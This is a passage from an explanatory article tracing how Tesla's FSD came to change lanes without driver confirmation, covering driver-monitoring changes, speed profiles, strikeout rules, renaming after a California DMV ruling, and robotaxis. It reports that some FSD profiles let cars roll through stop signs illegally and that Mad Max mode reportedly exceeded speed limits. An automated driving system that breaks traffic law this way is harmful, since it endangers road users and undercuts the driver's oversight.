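In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of owners a test version called FSD Beta, which could drive on city streets. *Release Notes*, from the Tesla software tracking site Teslascope, reproduces the instructions to those testers. The car would "make lane changes off highway", choose forks in the road, steer around objects and make turns. In the instructions, Tesla did not mention drivers confirming lane changes, but it told testers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and warned that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Tech Brew (2020) noted that Tesla had already been criticized for testing on public roads with untrained customers.

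Navigate on Autopilot still did the highway driving. On a single trip, a tester's car could change lanes by itself on the way to the highway, then wait there for the driver to confirm each change with the stalk, if the owner had left confirmation on. The stricter rule therefore applied on highways, which are easier for the software because they have no cyclists, junctions or parked cars, although mistakes there happen at higher speed.

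Version 10.3, a year later, let testers choose between profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs, these set how often the car changed lanes to gain speed, how closely it followed other cars, and how it responded to yellow lights and stop signs. Average and Assertive both allowed it to roll through stop signs, which is illegal. Navigate on Autopilot had a separate setting for how readily the car overtook, but testers who chose a profile with more overtaking also got rolling stops.

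### FSD moves onto the highway, 2023

FSD Beta took over highway driving with version 11.3. Not Tesla App's *Update 2022.45.5 (FSD 11.3)* (2023) dates the first release to 14 February 2023. The next build reached regular testers on 8 March, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Launches FSD Beta 11.3.1 for Regular Testers* (2023). About 363,000 American cars had FSD Beta by then, judging by a recall that February.

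In release notes republished by the app maker Tessie (2023), Tesla explained that FSD Beta replaced "the legacy highway stack, which is over four years old". That software had driven the car on highways since about the time Navigate on Autopilot came out. Tesla wrote that it still relied on several neural networks that each processed one frame from one camera at a time. The new networks processed video from several cameras.

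A single frame shows where a car is but not how fast it is approaching, so another part of the old software presumably had to work out the speed by comparing frames. That may be one reason Consumer Reports' Model 3 kept pulling out in front of fast cars in 2019, though Tesla didn't make that connection.

The notes mention on-screen text that announces planned manoeuvres, but again they don't mention confirmation. Owners who had kept confirmation on for the highway therefore seem to have lost it when they installed the update, unless they turned FSD Beta off. Tesla gave only engineering reasons for the switch, such as smoother control and better decisions. It didn't discuss whether the driver should still approve lane changes.

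The update also took away a smaller control, the ability to set the following distance by tilting a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. According to Not a Tesla App, the same movement now switched between profiles.

### Speed profiles and the return of Mad Max

By April 2025, Tesla had renamed the profiles Chill, Standard and Hurry. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter in that month's US edition of the Model S owner's manual, drivers could still adjust the maximum speed and choose how far above the speed limit the car might go to keep up with traffic.

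Drivers lost the exact speed setting in October 2025, with version 14.1. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel now selected a profile "rather than your precise max speed offset". Tesla added two profiles around the same time. Sloth is slower than Chill and chooses lanes more conservatively, while Mad Max is faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often. McDee (2025), in *Tesla's "Mad Max" mode returns, stirring excitement and concern*, described Mad Max as the most assertive style available.

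In 2018, Mad Max was the most aggressive overtaking setting in Navigate on Autopilot. With confirmation on, it only made the car suggest more lane changes. The 2025 version also makes the car drive faster, and the car carries out every extra lane change unless the driver stops it. Drivers who pick Mad Max therefore have more to supervise and less time to react.

Some drivers reported on social media that cars in the new mode exceeded the speed limit. NHTSA asked Tesla for information later that month. The agency added that the driver was "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2025).

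Tesla then made the default profile more cautious. The default was Standard in April 2025, but in January 2026 Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported a slower one, and the manual now lists Sloth as the default. The car remembers any other profile the driver selects, so an owner who tries Mad Max once will start the next trip in it.

The table compares the older feature with two editions of the US manual for FSD.

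| | Navigate on Autopilot, confirmation off (2020) | FSD (April 2025) | FSD (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices for speed-based lane changes | Off, or Mild to Mad Max | Chill, Standard, Hurry | Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry, Mad Max |
| Top speed | The driver sets it | The car sets it and the driver can adjust it | The car works it out from the profile, speed limit and traffic |
| What the driver's hands must do | Stay on the wheel | Stay on the wheel | Be ready to take over |
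| Main check on the driver | Force on the wheel | Cabin camera | Cabin camera |

FSD has no *Off* setting for speed-based lane changes, so a driver who wants none can only choose a gentle profile and cancel any lane changes the car still attempts.

### Is there any way to make FSD ask first?

The May 2026 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that FSD, unlike Navigate on Autopilot, "does not require confirmation before a lane change". The chapter lists no option to require it. Drivers who want to confirm lane changes have to turn FSD off and use Autosteer with Navigate on Autopilot, if their car has it. They can switch between FSD and Autosteer only while parked.

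FSD has one confirmation, called *Brake Confirm*. When a driver starts FSD from a parking space by tapping the touchscreen, the car waits for a brief press of the brake pedal, unless the owner has turned this off. The car then makes every lane change without confirmation. The driver doesn't have to choose a destination, because the car can suggest one or follow the route it calculates as most probable.

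Drivers can still request a lane change with the turn signal. Tesla says they can stop one that the car has begun by cancelling the signal, or by intervening with the steering wheel or another control. Cancelling the signal is less disruptive, because steering or braking switches FSD off and the driver has to start it again.

In an English-language edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for Mexico, from August 2026, Tesla warns that this gentler method may not work once a lane change is in progress. The turn signal "may not cancel the maneuver", Tesla says, and the driver should steer or use other controls. Tesla also describes the driver's signal as a way to "indicate your preference", while in the US edition from May the driver uses it to "tell" the car to change lanes. Either the software differs between the two countries or Tesla revised the text over the summer. If American cars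 now behave the same way, the only dependable way to stop a lane change in progress also turns the system off, which drivers in the IIHS survey seemed reluctant to do.

To veto a lane change, the driver also needs warning of it. Tesla's US manual describes a highway message that appears when the car is taking an action such as a lane change, which may be too late to prevent it. The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* adds that the system may not always signal before changing lanes, and the US edition warns that the car "can suddenly swerve" even when conditions seem normal. Tesla doesn't state how often any of this happens. But if the signal or message comes late, the driver learns of the lane change when the car moves, which is step 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

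### Watching the driver

Tesla tightened its check on drivers' attention as it left them fewer decisions to make. In 2024, the cabin camera replaced force on the steering wheel as the main check for FSD in cars with a cabin camera. The camera checks whether the driver keeps looking away from the road or is holding a phone. The car prompts the driver to apply force to the wheel only if the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly.

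This fixes the most obvious flaw in the 2019 design, which let a driver read a phone with one hand resting on the wheel. BMW's system requires the driver to look in the mirror before a lane change, but Tesla does not describe any such check.

Between April 2025 and May 2026, Tesla also dropped its instruction to keep both hands on the wheel while using FSD, which it had called "a hands-on feature". Now the driver must pay attention and be ready to take over. Drivers using the older feature still approve each lane change by default and must keep their hands on the wheel.

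The penalties for inattention became easier to avoid. A driver who ignores several warnings gets a "strikeout" and loses the system for the rest of the trip, and five strikeouts bring a week's suspension. In April 2025, Tesla's policy was to remove a strikeout after seven days without another, but by May 2026 the period was three and a half days. A driver who struck out once every four days would have been suspended after the fifth strikeout under the earlier rule, but under the later one could strike out about 91 times a year without being suspended, because each strikeout would be removed before the next.

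Some cars don't have the camera check. According to Tesla's August 2026 manual for an older Model S, again for Mexico, the system still relies on slight force on the wheel and suspends drivers after three strikeouts. FSD also changes lanes without confirmation in these cars, so the 2019 gap remains.

### What American buyers get in 2026

On 22 January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada, CBT News reported. Autosteer had come with every Tesla for nearly seven years, according to Electrek (2026). New cars still have cruise control that follows traffic, but most buyers who want automated steering need an FSD subscription at $99 a month. The Model S, the Model X and the most expensive Cybertruck still included FSD, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*. In mid-February, Tesla also stopped selling FSD as a one-time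 purchase for $8,000.

Navigate on Autopilot is now found mainly in cars Tesla has already sold. Tesla's *About Autopilot* lists the feature as part of Enhanced Autopilot for cars built before about April 2024. North American buyers can no longer order that package.

The feature also has a new name. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Its objections included an advertising line that promised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing there, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

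Tesla's US manual still used the name Navigate on Autopilot in May 2026, but by August the name had changed to Navigate on Autosteer. The ruling covered marketing, so it probably didn't require Tesla to rewrite the manual, though the timing suggests a connection. In places Tesla instead calls the feature "Navigate on Self-Driving", and owners of some cars now confirm a lane change by pulling the "Self-Driving stalk". "Navigate on Self-Driving" is arguably a worse name than the old one, because the feature needs the driver's approval to change lanes.

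The settings, including confirmation by default, have hardly changed since 2020. In its 2019 announcement, release notes and manuals, Tesla did not report how many owners kept confirmation on, although it could presumably count them from the data its cars send back. Many may have, since people often leave default settings alone, but owners who paid thousands of dollars for Enhanced Autopilot were probably keener than most to try turning it off. The number would help in judging Tesla's claim about customer demand and in interpreting the crash record, since a low count of lane-change crashes would be less reassuring if most drivers were still confirming.

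### Cars with nobody to ask

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. The first cars without an employee on board followed in January 2026. By November, Tesla was running them in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver.

In September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, so no one inside could take over from the software. By October, the robotaxis had driven more than 3.3 million miles without supervision.

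Those miles are weak evidence about whether an owner can stop supervising FSD. The robotaxis operate in limited areas, and by August they were running version 15 of the software, which Tesla had not yet released to customers. A customer's Tesla remains at Level 2, and its owner's manual reads, "You are driving Model S at all times."

### One plan or several decisions?

At the launch of Autosteer in October 2015, Musk told reporters that drivers should keep their hands on the wheel for the time being, but that eventually "there won't be (steering) wheels or pedals", as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Tesla Cars Can Now (Almost) Drive Themselves*. The Cybercab closely fits that description. Tesla's promises between 2016 and 2019 also pointed toward removing the driver, so the company clearly intended this from the start.

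The steps in between look much less planned. Tesla presented the 2019 option as a convenience and the 2023 switch as an engineering improvement. It seems to have ended free Autosteer for commercial reasons. Electrek called the move "somewhat desperate" at a time of weak demand and profits, and TechSpot noted that Musk's pay award includes a milestone of 10 million active FSD subscriptions. The new names followed legal pressure. Some changes, such as the camera check and the slower default profile, went in the opposite direction.

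Tesla missed Musk's 2020 target for letting people look out of the window. In 2026, its cars use the cabin camera to warn owners who look away from the road too often.

Confirmation seems to have disappeared from FSD as a side effect. If Tesla had been phasing it out in stages, it would probably have made unconfirmed lane changes the default in Navigate on Autopilot once it trusted the software enough. It has not done so in more than seven years. Tesla may never have trusted the older software enough, or it may have stopped working on a feature it was already calling "legacy" in 2023.
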